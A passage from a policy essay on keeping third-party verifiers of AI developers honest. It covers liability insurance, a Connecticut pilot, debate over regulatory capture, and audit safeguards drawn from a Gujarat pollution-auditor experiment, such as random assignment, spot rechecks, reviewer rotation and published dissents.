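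The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a reason to hire demanding inspectors. But an insurer with a $1 billion limit would pay only 1% of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. Insurance would therefore work better for moderate harms than for the extreme ones the FRONTIER Act mainly addresses.

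Some states are experimenting too. Connecticut will let its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. The pilot could provide early evidence on whether verifiers compete by being rigorous or lenient.

The Government Accountability Office's yearly reports under the July FRONTIER Act would also cover anything that threatens verifiers' independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, before verifiers had assessed anyone, so Congress would not learn much about verifiers' conduct until later reports.

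### The charge that safety rules are themselves capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American airline industry from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airline.

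In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. The economic logic is sound, since the cost of complying with a rule often depends little on a company's size. A $5 million yearly bill is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

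Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. Similarly, a company reaches the middle tier of the July FRONTIER Act only after spending at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. A $5 million cost would add about 1.5% to a year's spending at that level, which would hardly keep out a serious competitor.

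Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Anthropic's October draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a model, including Anthropic's own, and the six companies in the White House accord helped set their own deadlines. Sacks's warning is a good reason to examine what companies propose, whether that is strict rules, light rules or voluntary promises. Legislators can ask whether a proposal would constrain the company backing it at least as much as its rivals.

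### Checks a legislature can run

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited also polluted less.

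The researchers introduced the changes together and later added bonuses for accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change helped. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. Still, a legislature could copy the whole arrangement. A fee of 0.1% on the yearly AI spending of a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier would raise about $3.3 million, enough to pay for the $2.4 million of reviews. The regulator could exclude review firms that have conflicts of interest or lack the right skills, then choose among the rest by lottery.

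Repeating tests works best when nobody knows in advance which ones the regulator will repeat. If it repeats a random 10%, a verifier that falsified 20 results has an 88% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. One that falsified only three has a 27% chance, so the regulator should always repeat the few tests on which a decision depends. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but would not require regular checks.

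Rotating reviewers limits how long they have to grow too close to a company. The lead partner on an American company's financial audit must change every five years, and European companies must usually change audit firms after ten years. A developer that released six models a year would release 30 in five years, so AI reviewers should probably change more often than financial auditors. Replacing half the team each year would keep some reviewers who remembered the earlier models.

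Reviewers should also be able to publish their disagreements. The US nuclear regulator lets employees file a formal dissent and ask the agency to make the case public. An AI law could require every review to include any dissent, with secret details in a separate annex for officials. If the FAA had had a similar rule, Congress could have read its specialists' objections to the 737 MAX's rudder cables before airlines began flying the plane. Those objections didn't concern the software involved in the crashes, but they would have shown that FAA managers were overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour.
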